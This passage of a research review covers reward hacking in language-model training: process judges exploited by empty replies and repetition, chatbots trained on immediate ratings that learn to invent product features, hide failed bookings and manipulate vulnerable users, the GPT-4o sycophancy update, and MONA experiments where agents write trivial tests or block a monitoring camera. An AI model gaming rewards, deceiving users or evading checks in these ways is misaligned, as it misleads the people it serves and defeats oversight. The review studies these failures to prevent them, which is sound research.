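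PURE averaged 49.3 per cent accuracy on five benchmarks without using any correct answers, compared with 48.3 per cent for a model trained only on correct answers. On one benchmark, training with step scores matched that model's accuracy with about 30 per cent as many updates. When Cheng, Qiao and colleagues added correct answers for a tenth of the problems, the average rose to 53.3 per cent. However, one benchmark, the AMC 2023 contest, accounted for 4.5 of the 5 points gained over answer-only training. The average gain on the other four was 0.6 points.

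The minimum also created a new loophole. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so very short answers are safe. At training step 270 of a run that used only step scores, the model began to write replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The reward model gave these high scores because it processes text from left to right, so its scores couldn't reflect that no solution would follow. This happened in every run that trained without correct answers.

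### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. They measure that chance with a second policy, called the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. A reward model learns to predict the change, so the prover doesn't have to run during training. Each step is then reinforced according to

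$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where Q^π is the chance that the policy in training succeeds after the step, A^μ is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the weight on progress.

If the prover is the policy itself, the extra term adds nothing, because policy-gradient training already reinforces steps by how much they improve the policy's chances. A very strong prover doesn't help either, since it can recover from almost any step. Suppose the policy succeeds 30 per cent of the time after a good step and 10 per cent after a bad one. A prover that gives the same policy four attempts succeeds 76 and 34 per cent of the time, which widens the gap from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts, it succeeds nearly 100 and 97 per cent of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points.

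Setlur and colleagues compared this method with training on outcome scores alone, using models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Training with progress scores raised accuracy on maths problems by more than 7 per cent over outcome training. It also reached the same accuracy about six times as fast, not counting the solutions sampled to train the reward model. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though each policy soon became better than its prover.

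They also tried rewarding the strong prover's chance of success rather than the change in it. The policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can succeed after any number of rephrasings, so each one earns a high score, like the idle step in the opening example.

### Which repairs are potential differences

Potential-based shaping can't change the best policy, because the shaping rewards add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state's potential. The table compares total rewards for the two earlier solutions, without discounting or the reward for the final answer. For the last two rows, the score before the first step is 0.5.

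| Rule | Five steps at 0.9 | Twelve steps at 0.8 | Meets the conditions for potentials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 9.6 | no |
| Clip, η = 0.85 | 0 | −0.6 | no |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.8 | no |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 | no |
| Change in score, final score kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | no |
| Change in score, final potential zero | −0.5 | −0.5 | yes |

Under Delta, each step keeps its own score, which depends on the action the agent has just taken, so Delta is not a true potential difference even though neighbouring scores cancel. A policy can therefore get more reward by choosing a step that the judge scores highly over one that is more likely to lead to the right answer. Clip and the minimum limit the reward from padding, but they too can change which policy is best.

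Progress scores measure how much each step changes the chance of success. If they are exact, that chance ends at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the changes over a whole solution add up to the outcome minus the starting chance. Training that counted all later changes would therefore use potential-based shaping plus a second copy of the outcome reward. The best policy would stay the same, and the average update would get larger without changing direction.

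Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress. This lets the prover's success rate influence what the policy learns, for better or worse. In the patch-or-fix example, a prover that could never complete a half-finished fix would act like a potential that is too low at that point, and a large α could lead the policy to favor patching.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

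Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, apply the shaping guarantee to an AI judge. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, looks at two camera images of a robot's workspace and a one-sentence goal. It describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then picks the one closer to it. A second network learns a score r(s) from these choices, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to human choices. The score then becomes a potential:

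$$\Phi(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state}\\ 0.9\,\sigma(r(s)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here σ maps the score to the range from 0 to 1. The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below 1, the reward for reaching the goal. Whenever the second network improves, the algorithm recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored steps so that they still cancel.

The judges were small models with 8 billion and 16 billion parameters, and they were often wrong. On seven robot-arm tasks, they picked the better image between 48 and 75 per cent of the time. Always choosing the same position would have been right 49.5 per cent of the time. On four tasks, the judge chose the second image in 81 to 94 per cent of comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Asking it to describe the images first didn't prevent this bias.

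Even so, robots with these potentials learned faster than robots that got a reward only at the goal. Müller and Kudenko also tested adding the same kind of judgements directly to the goal reward. This worked about as well as the potentials on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others. On the two tasks where the judge did no better than chance, the potentials still helped slightly, while the direct reward made results worse than the goal reward alone. When every label was reversed in another test, the robot started slowly but still learned to maximise the true reward.

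This protection may be less useful for language models. The robots' algorithm learns the value of actions from single steps, so a potential can guide exploration before the first success. In policy-gradient training that uses the full return, the same potential would only act as a baseline.

### Longer tasks since DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) explains why the Chinese company DeepSeek gave up process reward models for its reasoning model. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A policy trained against a learned reward model will also exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches. It gave no measurements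 for the failed attempts and cautioned that they don't prove the approach unworkable.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble with several ways of dividing reasoning into steps and scoring them, including language-model judges and rule-based checks. None gave a useful learning signal with any of the three model sizes on either dataset. A score that seemed plausible for linear algebra didn't carry over to logic.

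When an agent acts on an environment, each action is a clear unit to score, but whether it was correct is less clear. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that judges of agents' actions usually have to estimate their worth from eventual outcomes. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes several attempts to score agents, including AgentPRM, which scores both how promising a situation is and how much progress a step makes, and SWE-TRACE, which scores software agents against written criteria.

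Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested what an agent's judge should see and be asked. Their main judge, JEV, answers a yes-or-no question with a score between 0 and 1 and writes no critique. They used it to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They showed the judge either the whole run or only the part up to the action being judged, and asked it either whether the task would succeed or whether the action had helped. The baseline was GRPO with outcome rewards alone.

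| What the judge sees | Question | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| no judge | none | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| run so far | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| run so far | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

A judge that can see the whole run gives almost the same answer for every action when asked whether the task will succeed. On that question, JEV's scores averaged 0.63 for actions that completed a subgoal and 0.58 for actions that changed nothing. When JEV was asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

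One run shows how early scores can mislead. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it first put the mug there cold. When JEV scored the steps using only the run so far, it gave this mistake 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. When it used the whole run, it gave them 0.60 and 0.76. The mistake still scored higher than going to the microwave, which got 0.50, so hindsight reduced the scoring error but didn't remove it.

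Liu and colleagues add half of each action's score, minus the group's average, to its GRPO advantage. An action gets credit for its own score but not for later ones. This combines a long judgement horizon with a one-step optimisation horizon for the judge's scores, while the outcome reward still reaches every action. The method now penalises below-average padding, but it still rewards the agent for repeating an action that scores above average.

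The judge cost only 22 to 30 dollars per training run and didn't have to be good at the task. JEV completed just 42.9 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself. The study took its baseline results from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may account for some of the gain. It also compared final success rather than learning speed, and its runs had at most 30 actions, far fewer than many software tasks need.

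Step rewards can be assigned without a judge. *AttnSR* (2026) traces the policy's attention, the weights it places on earlier text, back from its final response to find the steps that mattered. It rewards those steps if the final reward is above a running average and penalises them if it is below. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, this improved results at every checkpoint and used 29.9 per cent fewer interactions with the environment. The gain depended on which steps received the reward, since accumulating step rewards alone did not explain it.

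### When training exploits the judge

Step scores can speed up learning, and written critiques make it easier for designers to spot a bad criterion. But agreement rates such as 84 or 90 per cent come from runs that weren't optimised against the judge, and training moves the policy towards steps the judge overrates.

Agents can exploit even sensible criteria. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge that rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest code. An agent can satisfy this judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The remedy is programmed checks for repeated commands and similar tricks, which can deduct a point but never award one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a self-improving agent that raised its score with a change that adopted the judge's phrasing but had no real content.

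Retraining the judge on the policy's latest behaviour, as the web-agent training method *WebRL* does, can close some loopholes. However, the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) still describes keeping judges reliable under sustained training as an open problem. Programmed checks are harder to exploit, but they cover only what someone has managed to specify.

The most practical safeguard is to keep measuring some outcomes that the judge can't influence. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues recorded how often their model's answers were right, even in runs that trained on step scores alone. When accuracy dropped sharply while the step scores rose, they noticed that the model had started writing empty replies. On a task with no checkable answer, they would have seen only the rising scores.

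## Feedback given before the consequences are known

Users usually can't check personal advice when they rate it. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can press thumbs up straight away, but finds out only after buying it whether the television does what they need. A rating given before then depends on the user's expectations, which the chatbot has just influenced.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

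In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues use two quantities to describe the problem. Both are based on EU(s, z), the utility a user can expect when the world is in state s and the conversation has left them in state of mind z. Utility is the return from what the user does next.

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

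Here b is the user's belief about the world after the conversation, and P_W is the corresponding prediction from a world model, a separate program that forecasts outcomes. The formulas differ only in which of these two they use. The user's state of mind still affects the hindsight value, because it determines what the user decides to do.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the cheapest one has a 30 per cent chance of having it. A suitable purchase is worth 1 point, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot honestly reports the 30 per cent, buying has an expected value of −0.4, so the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the chatbot claims that the television definitely has 8K, the customer buys it and expects 1 point. Ratings based on the customer's expectations therefore favour the false claim, 1 to 0. Ratings based on what happens afterwards would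 average −0.4 for the false claim, which is worse than the 0 for the honest report.

Liang and colleagues use a language model as a world model to simulate the purchase and its outcome. The simulation has to be independent of the chatbot's advice, for example because the world model's prompt leaves out the conversation. If the simulation were based on the chatbot's false claim of 8K resolution, it would produce a happy customer, and the claim would be rewarded again.

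An independent world model can still be inaccurate. If it wrongly put the chance of 8K at 60 per cent, the false claim would earn 0.2 points on average, so training would still reinforce it. But the chatbot couldn't raise the simulated odds further by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues also work out how much hindsight is enough. If the judge sees N steps of consequences, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the judge's estimate of the difference between two policies is off by at most

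$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0 steps, about 3.1 for N = 10 and about 0.05 for N = 50. Consequences that are slow to appear need a long simulation, and the formula assumes the simulated steps are right.

### Advisers trained on immediate and later ratings

The experiments covered a shop, a restaurant guide and a site for online courses. Each had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In every conversation, the chatbot had a table of three options with their prices and eight features, some marked unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features and had a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. In some conversations, the customer could see the prices or wanted the cheapest suitable option.

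Two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as advisers. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. It compared pairs of conversations and chose the one with the more satisfactory service, which produced 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation in each task. The researchers collected immediate feedback right after the customer's decision, and hindsight feedback after the customer had learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement.

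They measured true utility on a scale from −1 to 1. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price the customer paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. The researchers used two training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) fits a reward model to the comparisons, then uses it to score the adviser's new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the adviser to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

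| Feedback | Training method | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the adviser's own small model | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. If no one had bought anything, the average would have been 0. The chatbots learned to invent or exaggerate good features and play down bad ones, for example by claiming that televisions without 8K had it.

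With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, but satisfaction ended far below its level with immediate feedback. A designer choosing by highest final rating would have picked the worst adviser in the table.

PPO did significantly more harm than DPO when the feedback was immediate, possibly because PPO keeps generating new answers and reinforcing whatever the reward model overrates. With hindsight feedback, the two methods reached the same utility. Llama-3-8B showed the same general pattern in the restaurant and course tasks. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, and hindsight feedback raised utility substantially.

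Liang and colleagues then gave models trained only on shopping conversations three standard tests of truthfulness and related behaviour. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up content, Llama-3-8B scored 57 per cent before this training, 50 per cent after immediate feedback and 58 per cent after hindsight feedback. Its average over four hallucination tests in TrustLLM was 44, 43 and 50 per cent respectively. Immediate feedback thus clearly lowered the HaluEval score but barely changed the TrustLLM average. The hindsight-trained model also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and refused more requests for private email addresses.

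### How people rated the two advisers

The researchers also tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, chose which questions to ask, read the model's pre-generated answers and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated the service again. Buyers then decided whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used these decisions to calculate the regret rate.

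| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The advisers' first ratings differed by 0.05 points, which is well within chance with about 100 people per adviser. Among people who used the misleading adviser, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

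People in the study reacted to bad news about a purchase much as the simulated customers did, but the purchases were imaginary and the median session took just under five minutes. In a separate check of the simulated judge, 30 people evaluated each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority on all ten. Ten scenarios are too few to establish how reliable the judge is, because one that agreed with the majority only 74 per cent of the time would still get all ten right about once in twenty tries.

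### What the simulated outcome leaves out

Feedback given in hindsight can correct only the errors that the evaluator is shown. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a hindsight-trained adviser recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model and it met the requirement, so a report covering only that purchase gave the customer no reason to complain. The true utility was 770/950, or 0.81. A version called oracle hindsight, which reveals the full information, would have shown the customer that the cheaper model was also suitable.

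Shops are also unusually easy to simulate because a table lists each product's features. No such table exists for a career change, and its result depends on many later choices. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture such long chains of cause and effect. Waiting for real outcomes would avoid simulation errors, but it takes time and lets an agent gain reward through multi-step reward hacks that influence the outcome.

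### Earlier experiments with thumbs-up training

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown that training on immediate ratings can teach a chatbot to deceive or manipulate users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and users tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

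In simulated therapy conversations where only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75 per cent of it, improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking claims, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

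Feedback can arrive after some consequences and still come too early, as it did in one task from Williams and colleagues. Users who were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking, asked a chatbot for advice, acted and then continued the conversation. The researchers made the action feel good at first, so users who went ahead could give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to omit the drawbacks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, but argue that some real users might respond this way. The same problem arises at the fork whose right-hand branch gives 50 points one step before it takes 50 away.

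They also tried optimising over up to ten steps of conversation. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, so the result is weak evidence about whether a longer optimisation horizon would make manipulation worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday and finished about a day later.

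In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changes to memory and to the use of fresher data may also have contributed. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

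Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small A/B test, which gives different users different versions, liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Like the first ratings in Liang and colleagues' human study, an A/B test of whether users like an answer collects their opinions before they know its consequences.

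Measuring a slightly later outcome didn't help either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, according to four employees, users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version. They add that the version OpenAI restored was among those its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

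OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour block a launch, even if A/B results looked good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes give people other than the rating user a say in whether to release a model, but they don't by themselves change what the model learns from.

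In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details of either. It said the company also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

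### Return visits

People can return to a chatbot because it helped them or because they have become attached to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two reasons in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

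In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. First-session ratings therefore overestimated how much people would like the relationship-seeking versions later.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Relationship-seeking versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. Yet four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A company that trained on return visits could reward a model for making people want to come back, even as their enjoyment declined and their well-being stayed the same.

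Sycophancy seems to have a similar effect. Cheng (2025) found that people who discussed a real past conflict with a sycophantic model rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This suggests that return visits share much of the bias of immediate ratings, even though they reflect a longer period of judgement.

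### Regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand personal value judgements and decisions to the chatbot. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Regret looks like a better signal than these ratings because it depends on how things turned out.

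When a conversation contained signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the type of harm. They were well below average if users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. Ratings were above average if users had adopted false beliefs, because most of these users still held the beliefs and saw nothing to regret.

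The split is partly a result of the method, since the researchers often used signs of regret to help identify the first kind of harm. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers. Still, the comparison shows why waiting longer for feedback may not be enough. Customers discover that a television lacks 8K, but a person who now believes in a conspiracy may rate the chatbot just as highly a month later.

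Anthropic's training signal was less biased than the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For prompts designed to invite this kind of harm, the model picked the best of up to 32 responses. Picking from a larger set did not much change how often the chosen response was harmful.

### Well-being

Measuring well-being comes closer to what designers say they want, but the result depends on when they measure it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 per cent of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60 per cent of the control group.

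Advice conversations lowered well-being at first, but two to three weeks later well-being did not differ from the control group's. Advice would have scored badly on well-being measured right after the conversation and well on the number of people who followed it, but neither score would have predicted the later result.

Some harms also arise outside the product. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 advice conversations with it over three weeks. The title gives the main result. If other people become more tiring to talk to, users may well turn to the chatbot more often, and measuring success by return visits would then count the harm as success.

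Later measurements also need a control group. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, with or without personalisation. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly through repeated use. A developer who had tested only the personalised versions could easily have attributed the change to personalisation.

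Even well-designed measures of well-being may give a weak signal. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being programme for students, found that loneliness and belonging improved over time, with standardised effects of 0.03 and 0.04. If two versions of a chatbot differed by 0.04 standard deviations in their effect on well-being, a simple comparison would need about 9,800 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

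A large company can find that many users to test a finished model. Training on the same outcome is harder, because a user's well-being after a month depends on dozens of conversations and everything else in the user's life. The algorithm would have to work out which replies affected it, like the agent that learned only the total of its 50 coin flips. Statistical surrogates, which predict late outcomes from early measurements, can shorten the wait, but the model then trains on a forecast again.

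## Short-sighted training as a guard against reward hacking

The advice chatbots went wrong because people scored them before the consequences appeared. Scoring an agent on consequences carries a different risk, because far-sighted training can teach it to fake the measured outcome over several steps, as when the coding agent weakened its project's tests. Some safety researchers therefore shorten the optimisation horizon. An overseer judges each action when the agent takes it, and no later reward can reinforce that action.

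### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed agents of this kind in 2014. In his account, an agent called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest estimate. In chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best, even if a stronger one exists.

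Such an agent acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the less capable of the two limits its decisions. But Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its designers. By contrast, if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur merely does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice.

The ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would give an unnecessary detour 0.995 instead of 0, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.995 and Arthur takes it.

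*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* separates two foundations of Christiano's programme. The first is the intuition that people could build agents that do only what their supervisors would want, and so wouldn't lie to them. The second is Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), a set of algorithms for building such agents, which someone can doubt while still accepting the intuition.

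### How MONA works

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) applies this idea to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

Short-sighted training targets multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two coordinated steps, and not single-step hacks such as a reply that flatters the user. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment.

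Farquhar and colleagues argue that multi-step hacks can be harder to catch because there are more possible sequences than single actions, early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations no human has seen before. They compare the problem with a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The reward in Go is exactly right, so a baffling move that wins is good. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

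MONA drops all later rewards from the training objective and keeps two terms, both awarded for the current action:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The objective resembles heuristic-guided learning at λ = 0, with the overseer's forecast as the heuristic. Cheng and colleagues used that method to speed up learning, not to protect against a faulty reward.

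In the patch-or-fix example with tampering, no discount factor led the agent to choose the fix. MONA can lead it there because it changes the score as well as the horizon. The table shows what would reinforce the agent's first action under four arrangements, the first of which has no discounting.

| What reinforces the first action | Patch | Fix | Weaken the tests | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
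| All measured reward, now and later | 1 | 3 | 5 | weaken the tests |
| Immediate reward only | 1 | 0 | 0 | patch |
| Immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of real value | 1 | 3 | 0 | fix |
| Immediate reward plus the measured reward that later follows | 1 | 3 | 5 | weaken the tests |

In the third row, the overseer only needs to see no reason to think that weakening the tests is useful. They don't need to recognise it as an attack. If they mistake it for a valuable clean-up and give it 4 points, the agent will do it, but the hack is then a single step that the overseer could examine beforehand.

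### What the incentive theorem proves

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit formally with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. This is true exactly when the graph has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the quantity, to something the agent is scored on.

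Under ordinary training, the action a_i affects the state s_i, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward:

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\dots\to s_j\to r_j$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for action a_i count, and both depend on s_i alone. Since s_{i+1} and later states can't affect either score, the agent no longer has an incentive to prepare a later hack.

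The theorem leaves the agent one incentive, which is to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. This hack takes only a single step, and the advisers trained on immediate ratings learned it.

If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is also the best over the full horizon. If the approval equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every state, so it can do better than imitating the expert.

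However, both results measure performance by the task's own reward. If that reward is hackable, the "best" policy is the hack, and approval that perfectly predicts that policy's value reintroduces the hack, as in the last row of the table. The safety argument depends on an overseer who predicts what the designers want, which may differ from what the task's reward measures.

### The coding experiment

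In the main test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing the code. A second, fixed copy of the model rated each test for validity and correctness, but not for how well the tests covered the problem. The code's score was the fraction of those ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the code.

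These scores can be exploited, because ten copies of one correct test get full marks for quality and are easy to pass. Ordinary training reinforces easy tests because they raise the second score. MONA doesn't, because it reinforces tests only by their own rating.

Farquhar and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on identical scores, with ten random seeds each. With ordinary training, the measured return rose while performance on separate, high-quality tests fell. MONA agents had a lower measured return but solved the problems better.

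The change came gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a string, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by testing the same already sorted list ten times and submitting a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

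Since the feedback was the same, the difference comes from whether the second score could reinforce the first step. MONA agents also tried the hack during training, but nothing reinforced it. Although the overseer's rating was also flawed because it ignored coverage, it still led to useful tests.

The set-up makes hacking more likely than usual. The researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, because its developers had already trained it heavily on such problems and it would otherwise have had little left to learn. Without that instruction, the agent still learned the hack under ordinary training but learned nothing new under MONA. In early versions of the task, the model hardly ever tried to hack, and both methods produced safe agents.

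In a second two-step test, on loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to base decisions on a personal characteristic that the designers had ruled out, even with a monitor in place. A model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using that characteristic.

### Between failure and hacking

Two steps are too few to show what happens at intermediate horizons, so Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can put both boxes in the hole and score twice, although the designers count the second box as −1.

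The overseer's approval came from a program that had calculated the value of every state for an agent behaving as intended. The researchers added random noise to these values to imitate an overseer with poor foresight, and varied the optimisation horizon from one step to the full 50-step episode.

The agent failed to finish the task when the horizon was too short for the quality of the approval, and it blocked the camera when the horizon was too long. In between, it pushed in one box and stopped, as intended. With perfect approval, this behaviour appeared at a horizon of one step. With noisier approval, the best horizon was longer because the agent needed to see more of the real reward to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

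The range of safe horizons depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version of the experiment where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, designers could use a longer horizon before hacking appeared. Outside an experiment, designers won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they can't determine a safe horizon in advance.

Removing the approval made the task harder, because the agent needed a longer horizon to solve it. But the agent without approval avoided hacking better than one with very noisy approval. Random errors in the approval can make a bad state look valuable and lead the agent toward it.

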